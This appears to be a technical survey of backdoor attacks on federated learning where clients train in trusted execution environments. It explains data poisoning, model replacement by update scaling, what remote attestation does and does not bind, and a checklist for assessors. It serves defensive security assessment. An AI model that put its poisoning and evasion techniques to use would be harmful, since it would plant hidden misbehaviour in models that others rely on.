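# Backdoor attacks on federated learning when clients train inside trusted execution environments

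## Federated learning, backdoors and trusted execution environments

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own machine and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, because the text people type and the photos they take are good training data that people are reluctant to upload. Institutions can have similar concerns about sharing data. *EXCLAVEFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of competing banks that want a common fraud detector without showing one another their transactions.

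The server cannot inspect a client's data or training run, so it cannot easily tell an honest update from a malicious one. An attacker who controls a client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, and behave normally otherwise. One proposed defence is to make every client train inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A remote party can check which program runs in it. If the hardware works, the attacker can no longer make up an update, but can still choose the data the program trains on.

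### One round of training

Training goes in rounds. At the start of round *t*, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model, with parameters $w_t$. Client *k* trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, it computes how the error on that batch would change with each parameter, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After a fixed number of passes over its data, the client has a new model, with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends the server its update, which is the difference between the new model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model, then starts the next round.

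The standard rule for the averaging is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most widely used. With $S_t$ for the set of clients that take part in the round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

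(McMahan and colleagues average the clients' models rather than their updates. The result is the same, since the weights add up to one.)

The fraction $n_k/n$ gives more weight to clients with more examples. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 examples each, so each has a weight of one tenth. If one of them falsely claims to have 9,000, the total becomes 18,000 and its weight rises to one half. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn of this trick in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Some systems avoid it by weighting every client equally. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, do this and multiply the sum of the updates by $\eta/N$, where *N* is the number of clients in the whole system and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. With *m* clients in the round, $\eta = N/m$ gives the plain average, and a smaller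 $\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way towards it. Anyone who compares published attacks has to check which rule the experimenters used, because the same malicious update can move the global model a long way under one rule and hardly at all under another.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works by training two models on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model. This is why the server sends every client the same global model at the start of each round. Every client, including malicious ones, therefore regularly receives an up-to-date copy of the model, although an enclave may keep the machine's owner from reading it.

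Differences between clients' data, which are often large, also help the attacker. One person's phone is not a representative sample of everyone's, and some people use their phones far more than others. Honest updates therefore differ too, and a server that rejects unusual updates will also reject those from honest clients with unusual data.

### A backdoor in a sign detector

The textbook image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied a customer who outsources model training to an untrustworthy party. The experiment was not federated, but the backdoor is of the same kind. Gu et al. started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs and made copies of some stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the mixture. The yellow square is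 the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector that Gu and colleagues trained without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

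These percentages are the two measurements on which nearly all work on backdoors relies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. If *T* is the set of triggered test inputs, *f* the model and $\tau$ the target label, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in T : f(x) = \tau\}|}{|T|}$$

Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean test data. An attacker wants a high ASR and main-task accuracy close to an honestly trained model's, since a visible drop in accuracy would give the owner a reason to reject the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that some researchers call ASR "backdoor task accuracy".

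Both numbers need careful interpretation. Main-task accuracy is an average, so it can hide changes in individual classes. In the stop-sign experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%, so a defender who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate. The ASR should be compared with the rate at which an honest model assigns the same triggered inputs to the target class, because a sticker that covers part of a sign can confuse an honest model too. The yellow square alone cut the average accuracy of Gu and colleagues' honestly trained detector from 90.0% to 82.0%, so some triggered inputs may land in the target class without any backdoor. A careful test also leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise count as successes for the attacker.

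A backdoor's trigger can be a feature that occurs in ordinary scenes, rather than an added object such as a sticker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors. For example, their image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attacker then does not have to tamper with anything at test time, because such cars already have the trigger.

In the stop-sign experiment, the attacker produced the whole model. A malicious client in federated learning produces only one update among many, and averaging dilutes it, so planting a backdoor is harder in this respect. How an attacker overcomes the dilution depends on what the attacker can change.

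### Changing the data or changing the update

For example, ten clients of equal weight might train a sign detector together, with an attacker controlling one client whose disk holds 1,000 photographs of signs.

In the first case, the attacker pastes a yellow square onto 100 photographs of stop signs and relabels them as speed-limit signs. The attacker does not change the training program, and the client sends the resulting update. This is data poisoning with a poison rate (the altered share of the client's data) of 10%. The update moves the global model partly towards reading signs correctly and partly towards the backdoor, and the server gives it a weight of one tenth, the same as every other client's.

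The same client could instead train on the same 1,000 photographs and multiply its update by ten before sending it. The server's one-tenth weight cancels the multiplication, so the malicious update enters the global model at full strength. If the other nine updates are small or roughly cancel out, the new global model is approximately the attacker's model. This is model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure or the update itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced model poisoning, call this form model replacement. They report 100% accuracy on the backdoor task after a single malicious client took part in a single round. Their attacker can also add a term to the training objective that rewards the model for looking ordinary to the server's anomaly detector.

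The two cases differ in whether the agreed training program, unmodified, could have produced the update from some set of data that the client holds. It could have produced the update based on the 100 relabelled photographs, because the client made that update by running the program on them. It could not have produced the tenfold update, which came from a multiplication that the program does not contain.

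Model replacement can be much more effective than data poisoning. On a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by model replacement, and 400 to reach it by data poisoning. This fifty-fold difference is a good reason to try to prevent model poisoning. However, it comes from one task and from data poisoning methods used in 2018, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on how effective better-chosen data can be.

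The distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning also matters when reading older papers. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by altering data, which an enclave would seem to allow, but their attacker also ran the training. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the step size and batch size before the training would converge. A client that cannot change the program cannot make these adjustments, so this kind of success does not automatically carry over to enclaves. Papers also define the terms differently. Guo and colleagues count a client that manipulates the output of its own training under data poisoning, and reserve "model poisoning" for tampering by the party that runs the aggregation. Under the definition used here, a client that rescales its update is poisoning the model.

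### Enclaves and remote attestation

Disk encryption protects stored data, and network encryption protects data in transit. But while a program is running, its data are normally readable in memory, and whoever administers the machine can view or change them. TEEs are designed to prevent this. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines confidential computing by its use of a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" that prevents unauthorised access to, or modification of, applications and data in use.

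ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes how a processor protects an enclave's data. The data stay encrypted in main memory. When the workload needs the data, the processor decrypts them with a key specific to that workload, computes on them in isolation from all other software, and encrypts the results as they leave. The operating system cannot access the key, even with the highest privileges.

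Isolation alone would not help a server on the other side of the world, which has no way of seeing whether a client used an enclave or what it ran there. That is the job of remote attestation, a hardware-signed report on what is running in the enclave. For a client in federated learning it goes like this:

1. The client's machine loads the agreed training program into an enclave.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out different if anyone has altered the code.
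3. The hardware writes the hash into a report, together with details such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key that it protects. The manufacturer of the processor has in turn signed that key.
4. The server follows the signatures back to the manufacturer's public key, which shows that a genuine processor made the report. It then compares the hash with the one that it expects for the agreed program.

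*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the roles in remote attestation. The client's machine is the attester, and its signed report is the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. In federated learning, the server can be both verifier and relying party.

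The report must also be tied to the update. Otherwise, an attacker could run the correct program in the enclave, obtain a valid report, and send it with an update produced elsewhere. ANSSI says this could be done by including in the report a session key for an encrypted channel. The server can then require updates to arrive through that channel, which ends inside the enclave. Attested training is local training in an enclave under such a rule, where the server accepts an update only with a valid attestation.

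If all of this holds, the owner of the client's machine cannot rewrite the training program, change any settings the measurement covers, or rescale the update before it reaches the server. These conditions may not hold, because ANSSI considers current technology too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and the owner of a malicious client is such an administrator.

Even perfect hardware would not stop a client from training on poisoned data, because the photographs and their labels come from the client's disk, outside the enclave. The program would accept a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" as a valid training example. The processor would protect that example from tampering, train on it correctly, and sign an accurate report of the code that ran. Birkholz and colleagues describe systems that verification has shown to be in a good state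 "for some value of 'good'", and in attested training "good" means that the right program ran.

Guo and colleagues point out that a client can alter its dataset between rounds without changing the ordinary attestation report, because the report covers the code but not the data. Adding a fingerprint of the data to the report would expose later changes, but it would not show whether the data was already mislabelled when the fingerprint was taken.

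An honest update is $\Delta_k = F(w_t, D_k)$, apart from the random order in which the program takes the examples. The server supplies the global model $w_t$, the enclave keeps the training procedure $F$ fixed, and the owner of the machine supplies the data $D_k$. *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (2024) starts from the same premise, that TEEs leave an attacker control of only the training data, and develops an attack within that limit. The attacker can no longer scale up the update to offset its dilution by averaging, but $D_k$ is large and the attacker can fill it with almost anything. The remaining question is what an attacker can achieve by choosing the data alone.

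## Stating the threat model: what the enclave fixes and what the attacker still controls

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, what the attacker can do and what counts as success. Zhang, Gong and Reiter give one in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, which introduced the DPOT attack. They assume that every client, including the malicious ones, runs trustworthy training software, and that the server can authenticate each update as output from that software. They also assume that the server sends out the real global model and follows its aggregation rule. A malicious client can influence its update only by altering the data it feeds into the software.

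Other researchers usually assume a stronger attacker. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines data poisoning in almost the same way, but its defence is designed for an attacker who can also poison the model. In *FLAME* (2021), model poisoning requires full control of a client, which the owner of an ordinary machine has. Attested training is meant to take some of that control from the owner.

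Zhang, Gong and Reiter cite *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024), a backdoor defence that uses enclaves, for their security setting. *CrowdGuard* puts an enclave on every client so that clients can examine one another's models without being able to copy them. However, training inside the enclave is optional, partly because of the computation it requires, and the attacker can change the training process or replace parameters with arbitrary numbers. CrowdGuard therefore has the hardware that a data-only threat model needs, but doesn't require clients to use it for training.

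Assuming a faithful server also rules out attacks by the server's operator. Guo and colleagues consider an operator who omits some clients' updates, or who sends different models to different clients to learn about their data. Ruling out such attacks does little harm to an analysis of malicious clients, because a dishonest operator could plant a backdoor without any client's help.

### Why the attacker can read the model

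Zhang, Gong and Reiter give malicious clients white-box access to the global model, which means that they can read its parameters. This may seem odd when the training software runs in an enclave, which could keep the model to itself. Their reason is that clients use the global model for local inference, that is, to make their own predictions. A phone that suggests the next word without contacting a server needs a copy of the model, for example. (An enclave could also make the predictions and release only the answers, which would be a different threat model.)

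White-box access lets the attacker test datasets before choosing one to submit. An honest update is $F(w_t, D_k)$, where $F$ is the training procedure (Section 1). An attacker who has the global model $w_t$ and a copy of the training program can run $F$ outside the enclave, on any ordinary computer, with as many candidate datasets as time allows. The attacker then gives the enclave the dataset that produced the most useful update. The attestation report accurately describes this last run but doesn't cover the earlier ones. So although the attacker can't write an update directly, it can search through the updates that some dataset would produce. DPOT uses this access to recalculate its trigger for each new global model.

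The attacker can also test the next global model on triggered images to see how much of the backdoor survived the averaging. Under FedAvg, the change from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ is the weighted average of all the updates. An attacker who knows the averaging weights can subtract an estimate of its own contribution to estimate the other clients' combined contribution, though not what any one of them sent.

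An attacker without access to the model could still test the backdoor on a substitute trained on similar data. The results would be less exact, and the attacker wouldn't see whether the real model was learning the backdoor.

### One round, step by step

The client with 1,000 photographs of road signs on its disk receives the global model at the start of the round. The faithful server sends the right model, but the enclave must still check where the model it receives came from, because on most machines the owner's operating system carries the network traffic.

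Next, the enclave loads the photographs. The attestation report typically doesn't cover them because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the data may not be available when the enclave starts. The owner can therefore choose any photographs in every round. The owner may also control how the data is prepared. Guo and colleagues describe, for example, a participant who skips a step that should have filtered out certain data. The owner can't skip the filter if it is part of the measured program, but if the owner is supposed to run it beforehand, the report doesn't show whether that happened.

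Sentinel, the system Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, protects the data once it is loaded. Training runs outside the enclave, while a recorder inside it logs the program's path through its code and its use of important variables. Sentinel makes the loaded dataset, the learning rate and the batch size read-only before training begins, so an intruder who swaps the photographs halfway through would be caught. But the server has an expected value only for settings like the learning rate, not for the photographs, so if an intruder swaps them before loading, the server can't tell and Sentinel makes the poisoned set read-only.

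Labels come from the same disk, so the attacker can change them too. *FLAME* describes an attacker who changes the labels on pictures of 30 km/h signs to 80 km/h. Zhang, Gong and Reiter exclude clean-label attacks, which poison examples while keeping their labels correct, so their attacker must be able to change labels.

If the server weights clients by their number of examples, an attacker can gain influence by inflating that number. Equal weights, which Rieger and colleagues use, remove the problem. Otherwise, the enclave can count the examples itself, which stops the owner from reporting a false number but not from padding the dataset. In the ten-client system of section 1, an owner who supplies nine copies of each photograph would have 9,000 examples counted, raising the client's weight from one tenth to one half. The program would need to remove duplicates or cap the count, and slightly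 altered copies would get past a simple check for duplicates.

Less obviously, the owner also controls the order of the training data if the training program reads photographs in the order they are stored on disk. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) refers to earlier work that imitated a backdoor attack by using a malicious shuffle function to shape the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters). Shuffling inside the enclave helps only if the owner can't predict or influence the random seed, the starting number from which the program generates its random choices.

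If the owner knows the seed in advance, they can arrange the files so that the program shuffles them into any order they choose. If the program draws a fresh seed on every run, the owner can't plan the order, but if they can read the results, they can restart the program several times and forward the best one. A seed that the server encrypts to the enclave for each round would prevent both attacks, because the owner can't read it and restarting on the same data gives the same shuffle.

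Hyperparameters are the settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. They are fixed if the measurement covers them. If the program instead reads its learning rate from an unmeasured file on the owner's disk, its hash stays valid whatever the file contains, and the owner can enlarge the update by raising the learning rate, much as a forger would.

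At the end, the enclave signs the result. An old update could also carry a valid signature, so Sentinel's server sends each client a fresh random challenge at the start of every round. The client's signature covers the recorded measurements, the update and the challenge together:

$$\sigma_i = \text{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(H(\mathcal{CF}_i,\ \mathcal{CV}_i,\ \delta_i^{(t)},\ ch_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{CF}_i$ is the record of the program's path, $\mathcal{CV}_i$ the record of its variables, $\delta_i^{(t)}$ the update, $ch_i$ the challenge, $H$ a hash function and $sk_i$ a signing key that stays in the enclave. An attacker who replays an update from an earlier round has the wrong challenge, and one who alters the current update invalidates its signature.

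The signed update still travels over the owner's network connection. The owner can't alter it but can delay it, discard it or leave the machine switched off. An attacker can therefore skip a round in which a rehearsal went badly. Guo and colleagues also mention a more ordinary motive, saving money by training fewer rounds.

In the table below, "stated" marks what Zhang, Gong and Reiter assume or allow. "Implementation" marks what depends on how somebody builds the system.

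| Step | What attested training fixes | What stays open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the model | The faithful server sends the real global model | The client can read and copy it | Stated; the enclave's check on the model's origin is implementation |
| Choosing and loading data | The program trains on what it loads | Any content, with changes between rounds | Stated; preparation of the data is implementation |
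| Labels | Nothing | Any label the program accepts | Stated, as part of the data |
| Number of examples | The count, if the enclave does the counting | Padding with copies, unless the server ignores or caps the count | Implementation |
| Data order | The order, if the enclave shuffles unpredictably | The order on disk, if the program reads in sequence | Implementation |
| Random seeds | The seed, if it reaches the enclave in secret | Planned orders or repeated runs otherwise | Implementation |
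| Hyperparameters | Settings that the measurement covers | Settings in unmeasured files | Implementation |
| Running the training | The code | Nothing, if the enclave holds | Stated |
| Signing | The link between update and training software | Replay of old updates, unless the report includes a fresh challenge | Stated; freshness is implementation |
| Sending | The content of the update | Delaying or discarding it | Authenticity is stated; the rest is implementation |
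| Declining to take part | Nothing | Skipping any round | Implementation |

Two systems can fit the "stated" entries and still leave attackers with different amounts of power. If the program in an experiment shuffles, counts and sets its own learning rate, an assessor can learn little from the results about a system that leaves all of this to the client.

### Owners, malware and outsiders

The most powerful data-only attacker is the owner of a malicious client, who has the training program, the machine and, under white-box access, every global model the client receives. In each round the client joins, the owner can rehearse the training, change photographs and labels, and decide whether to send the update. The owner also has unlimited physical access to the processor, and the next section examines whether the hardware can withstand physical attacks.

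Malware may also infect an honest person's device. Guo and colleagues include such compromised participants in their threat model, and Sentinel's attackers break into client devices through software flaws. Malware that controls the operating system can give the enclave altered copies of the photographs and leave the originals alone, so the owner sees nothing wrong. It can also read the global model if the device stores it for local inference. It can repeat all this every round until somebody removes it. However, malware can't open the case and attach probes to the memory, so Sentinel's lack of a direct defence against physical attacks matters less here than against a hostile owner.

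An outsider plants data that clients will collect, without controlling any client. Zhang, Gong and Reiter give the example of putting stickers on road signs. Cars that photograph the signs add the trigger to their own training data, even if all their software is unmodified. Attestation doesn't prevent this, but the outsider is much weaker than the other two attackers. The outsider doesn't see the global model during training or know which clients photographed the stickers, and would have to replace the stickers to adapt the trigger.

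The outsider's main limitation is that they usually don't choose the labels. If someone correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign, training on that photograph teaches the model to ignore the sticker. The outsider then needs either a clean-label attack, which Zhang, Gong and Reiter exclude, or a labelling process that mislabels the sign because of the sticker. Some data, however, contain their own labels. In next-word prediction, the label is the next word in the text, so an outsider who gets clients to type or store a chosen sentence supplies both the input and the label.

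*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) would have classed the attacker in DPOT as unrealistic. It categorizes poisoning attackers by objective, knowledge and capability, and argues that only two combinations matter for production systems. One attacker knows nothing about the model and poisons data once, before training starts, which is roughly the outsider's position. The other reads the model and manipulates updates throughout training. The DPOT attacker fits neither description, because it reads the model and adapts every round but changes only data. Leaving out such an attacker makes sense in an ordinary system, where someone with that much access to a client could forge the update.

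Under attested training, an attacker who owns the client device or runs malware on it loses only the ability to forge updates, and keeps their knowledge and ability to adapt. The combination that Shejwalkar and colleagues set aside therefore becomes the one to worry about. Their objection still applies to attested systems when the attacker is an outsider.

Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients. With or without enclaves, it is doubtful that an attacker could control that share of a large deployment. For Google's keyboard app, with about a billion installations, it would be 250 million devices. The assumption is more plausible for a consortium of ten hospitals, where a single dishonest member already makes up 10% of clients.

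How often an attacker can repeat the attack also varies. Lin and colleagues distinguish single-shot attacks, which plant the backdoor in one round by scaling up the update, from multi-shot attacks, which build it up over many rounds without scaling. An attacker in attested training can't scale the update, so it generally has to use the multi-shot approach. In the DPOT experiments, all clients take part in every round, which gives malicious clients the most chances to attack. Many systems instead sample clients each round. If the server chooses 10 of 1,000 clients at random each round, a particular client will take part in about five of 500 rounds. The average share of malicious clients per round stays the same, but many rounds may have none, and honest updates can then weaken the backdoor.

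### What the server sees under secure aggregation

So far the server has been able to look at each update, but with secure aggregation it can recover only their sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients want to send 3 and 5 and they agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. The server adds these to get the correct total of 8, but neither message reveals anything by itself. Real protocols do this for every parameter and handle clients that drop out.

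Secure aggregation is meant to protect honest clients, whose updates can leak information about their data, but it also shields malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that it provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates, and *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also names it as a reason that malicious changes are hard to detect. The server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't discard an outlier. It can still measure the new global model's main-task accuracy on clean images, but it can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) because it doesn't know the trigger.

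A server-side enclave is another way to compute the sum. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains how each client checks the enclave by remote attestation and sends its contribution over an encrypted channel, and how the enclave adds up the contributions without exposing them to the server's operator. With this method, the program inside the enclave does have access to each update. Rieger and colleagues use that access to remove suspicious models inside the enclave before averaging the rest. An assessor therefore needs to know whether "the server can't see the updates" means that individual updates can't be compared at all, or only that no person can look at them.

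Random masks also complicate attested training. If the enclave passes the finished update to software outside the enclave for masking, the owner can change the update before it is masked, and the server cannot detect the change from the masked result. The client's enclave therefore has to apply the mask itself and sign the masked message.

### What counts as success

Zhang, Gong and Reiter define success by two numbers. The final global model must have an ASR above 50%, and its main-task accuracy must be within 2 percentage points of that of a model trained without the attack. If $w_T$ is the final model and $w_T^{0}$ the unattacked one, then

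$$\text{ASR}(w_T) > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\text{Acc}(w_T) - \text{Acc}(w_T^{0})| \le 0.02$$

Both conditions apply at the end of training, so a backdoor that works 90% of the time in round 50 but only 30% of the time by the last round counts as a failure. This definition suits a system that trains once and then releases its model. But if clients use each new global model as it arrives, as the argument for white-box access assumes, a backdoor can do damage even if it works for only part of the training.

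The 50% threshold is useful for comparing attacks, but attacks that fall below it can still do harm. A car maker would hardly accept a model that misreads 40% of stop signs that have a sticker on them, even though the attack would count as unsuccessful. An attacker who can easily retry against a fraud detector may be satisfied with a success rate well below 50%.

The 2-point limit applies to average accuracy, so an attack can meet it and still cause a large loss in one class. If a test set has ten equally common classes, accuracy on one could fall by 20 points while the other nine stay the same, and the average would fall by exactly 2 points.

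### Questions to answer before writing "data poisoning only"

The first five questions are about whether the phrase is true. If the answer to any of them is unsatisfactory, the attacker may have some power to poison the model. The answers to the remaining questions determine how much an attacker can do with data alone.

1. Does the training itself run under attestation on every client, or only some other step, such as validation?
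2. Does the measurement cover the settings, the shuffling and the preparation of data, or can the owner change any of these without changing the hash?
3. Does the signature cover the update and a fresh challenge for the round?
4. If the system uses secure aggregation, does the masking take place inside the client's enclave?
5. Is the expected attacker an owner with physical access, malware or an outsider, and does the hardware's maker claim to resist that attacker?
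6. Can clients read the global model, and do they receive every version or only the finished one?
7. Who writes the labels, and could an attacker change them?
8. How does the server weight clients, and can a client gain weight by copying its data?
9. Who supplies the random seed, and can the owner learn it before choosing the data or rerun the training to get another?
10. How many clients could one attacker control, how often would the server pick them, and can they change their data between rounds?
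11. Can anyone, or any program, compare individual updates before the server averages them?
12. What ASR would cause harm in this application, and would anyone notice a loss of accuracy in a single class?

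## Checking that attestation really excludes forged updates

Under attested training, the server rejects any update without a valid report from the client's enclave. This excludes forged updates only if the measured program gives the machine's owner no way to alter the result, the hardware keeps the owner out while the program runs, and nobody can sign reports outside a genuine enclave. An assessor can test the first condition by attacking the system's own software. The other two depend on the processor, and between September 2025 and November 2026 researchers broke one or both on Intel's and AMD's server platforms.

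### What a valid report establishes

The server's checks, which Sections 1 and 2 described, amount to three conditions. It accepts an update $\Delta$ for the challenge $ch$ only if

$$\text{Verify}_{pk}(R, \sigma) = 1, \qquad R_{\text{code}} = h^*, \qquad R_{\text{data}} = H(\Delta, ch)$$

Here $R$ is the report, $R_{\text{code}}$ is the code hash in it, $R_{\text{data}}$ is the field that ties the report to the update and the challenge, $\sigma$ is the signature, $pk$ is the endorsed public key, $h^*$ is the hash of the agreed program, and $H$ is a hash function.

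Only the signature depends on a secret. The attacker can know $h^*$, because the training program isn't confidential, and receives $ch$ like every other client. Anyone with the private key for $pk$ can write the expected hash into a report, add the hash of any update, and sign it. The server can't tell this report from a real one.

The attestation report also describes the program only as it started. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) defines attestation as showing a remote party which binary code is running and what its initial state was. If someone changes the program's memory after startup, the hash in the report stays the same, so the server relies on the hardware to prevent such changes.

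The amount of software the hash covers varies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a forum post whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud. On Azure machines protected by Intel TDX, the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's own software, and this layer manages separate measurements of the customer's operating system. Checking only the hardware's measurement would not verify anything about the training program.

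### Trying to get a bad update accepted

An assessor who controls a test client can find many mistakes without attacking the processor:

1. Multiply a finished update by ten and send it with its original report. The server should reject it, because the hash in the report no longer matches.
2. Change the learning rate in every file that the owner can edit. Either the update should stay the same or the measurement should change.
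3. Send the previous round's update and report again. The old challenge should give it away.
4. Start the enclave in debug mode, which lets a developer inspect and change its memory. The server should refuse reports from enclaves in this mode.
5. If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, try to log in as its administrator and edit the training program after the machine has started. No such login should exist.
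6. Sign a report with a key that the manufacturer has revoked. The server should have an up-to-date revocation list.
7. Register two clients with reports from the same processor. The server should notice, unless its operator has decided to allow this.
8. Relabel some photographs before the enclave loads them. The server should accept the update, since attestation leaves data poisoning open.

A system that passes all eight can still fail if its hardware does.

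### Running the whole training in the enclave

The simplest design puts the entire training program inside the enclave, if it fits. ResNet-18, an image classifier that Casella used, has 11.2 million parameters, which take up about 43 MB. Training it with Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, bringing the total to about 171 MB before any intermediate results. The program and its libraries need memory too. When Zhang and colleagues trained MobileNetV3-Small on a Raspberry Pi while testing Sentinel, the process used more than 1 GB, although the model's parameters occupy 6 MB.

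Early enclaves were too small to hold a whole model during training. Arm TrustZone, found in many phones and small devices, divides the processor into an ordinary world and a secure one, which usually has little memory. PPFL (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021), a system designed mainly for privacy, works within this limit. According to Casella, it trains a network's layers one at a time, which takes about three times as long and affects how well the model learns. Attack results from ordinary training may therefore not apply to such a system.

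Intel SGX protects part of an application. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that its encrypted memory is 512 MB on client hardware and up to 1 TB on later server processors. The server version has room for training, but to make that room Intel gave up the ability to detect when memory has been tampered with or replaced with old data. Several of the attacks below exploit this.

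Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so existing training software needs few changes. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend this protection to the graphics processors used to train most large models. The first of these, the H100, dates from 2023, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

Casella measured how much TDX slows federated learning. One server and three clients, each on its own two-processor machine, trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small for 100 rounds on three sets of small images. With TDX and encrypted connections, ResNet-18 took 68 minutes instead of 60 on handwritten digits, a factor of 1.13. The largest slowdown was for MobileNetV3-Small on the same digits, which took 78 minutes instead of 53, a factor of 1.47. Casella compared these results with earlier SGX experiments, where the factor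 ranged from 1.60 to 2.10. The SGX machines were older, so only the factors are comparable, not the training times.

Casella attributes much of the difference to SGX's constant switching between the enclave and the unprotected part of the machine, but in his ResNet-18 figures most of the slowdown comes from Gramine, a compatibility layer that lets ordinary programs run in SGX. Training on the digits took 115 minutes without protection and 190 minutes with Gramine but no enclave. Turning on the enclave added only 7 minutes. With MobileNetV3-Small, Gramine and the enclave each added about half an hour. An SGX system with a leaner compatibility layer might therefore be considerably faster.

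| Hardware | What it isolates | Room for training | Running time in federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | Tight on client hardware, ample on servers | 1.60 to 2.10 times normal, with encrypted connections |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Ample | 1.13 to 1.47 times normal, with encrypted connections |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Ample | Outside Casella's tests |
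| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Depends on the device | Outside Casella's tests |
| Arm TrustZone | A secure world beside the ordinary system | Usually little | About 3 times normal in PPFL |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Work on the graphics processor, alongside a protected virtual machine | Limited by the GPU's memory | Outside Casella's tests |

Virtual machines are convenient but less secure. Casella notes that TDX extends trust to the guest operating system, all its applications and the machine's administrators. This hardly matters to a bank that rents a cloud server, because the bank trusts its own administrators. In attested training, however, the administrator may work for the malicious client, so the fifth test above is important.

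### Recording or repeating the training

Another option is to train outside the enclave and have the enclave check the work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 scheme that repeats part of the training inside a TEE to detect skipped work or injected gradients. Suppose the enclave repeats each step with probability *q*, and the owner has tampered with *m* steps. The tampering escapes detection with probability

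$$(1-q)^m$$

If the enclave repeats each step with probability *q* = 10%, twenty altered steps all go undetected only about 12% of the time, but a single altered step goes undetected 90% of the time. Model replacement needs only one multiplication at the end, so the enclave has to check the final step in every round. The owner also mustn't learn which steps the enclave will repeat until the results are fixed.

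Sentinel (Section 2) instead logs every jump, call, return and branch during training, using extra instructions that its developers insert into the training program. Many similar systems compress this log into a hash, but Sentinel keeps it in full because training is a regular loop that a server can check quickly. The server compares the log with the expected path and stops at the first mismatch.

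The recorder also tracks the weights, gradients and loss (the model's measured error). These values have to change during training, so Sentinel cannot make them read-only as it does the settings and the loaded dataset. Instead, the server checks how they change. For instance, only the optimiser's steps may change the weights, and gradients must come from backpropagation, the standard calculation that traces the model's error back through its layers.

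Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each test once with similar data on every client and once with only half of the classes on each client. One backdoor attack redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and the other replaced honest updates with malicious ones. Under FedAvg, the attack success rate ranged from 8.4% to 70.5%. With Sentinel, it was 0% in all eight settings, and main-task accuracy stayed close to FedAvg's.

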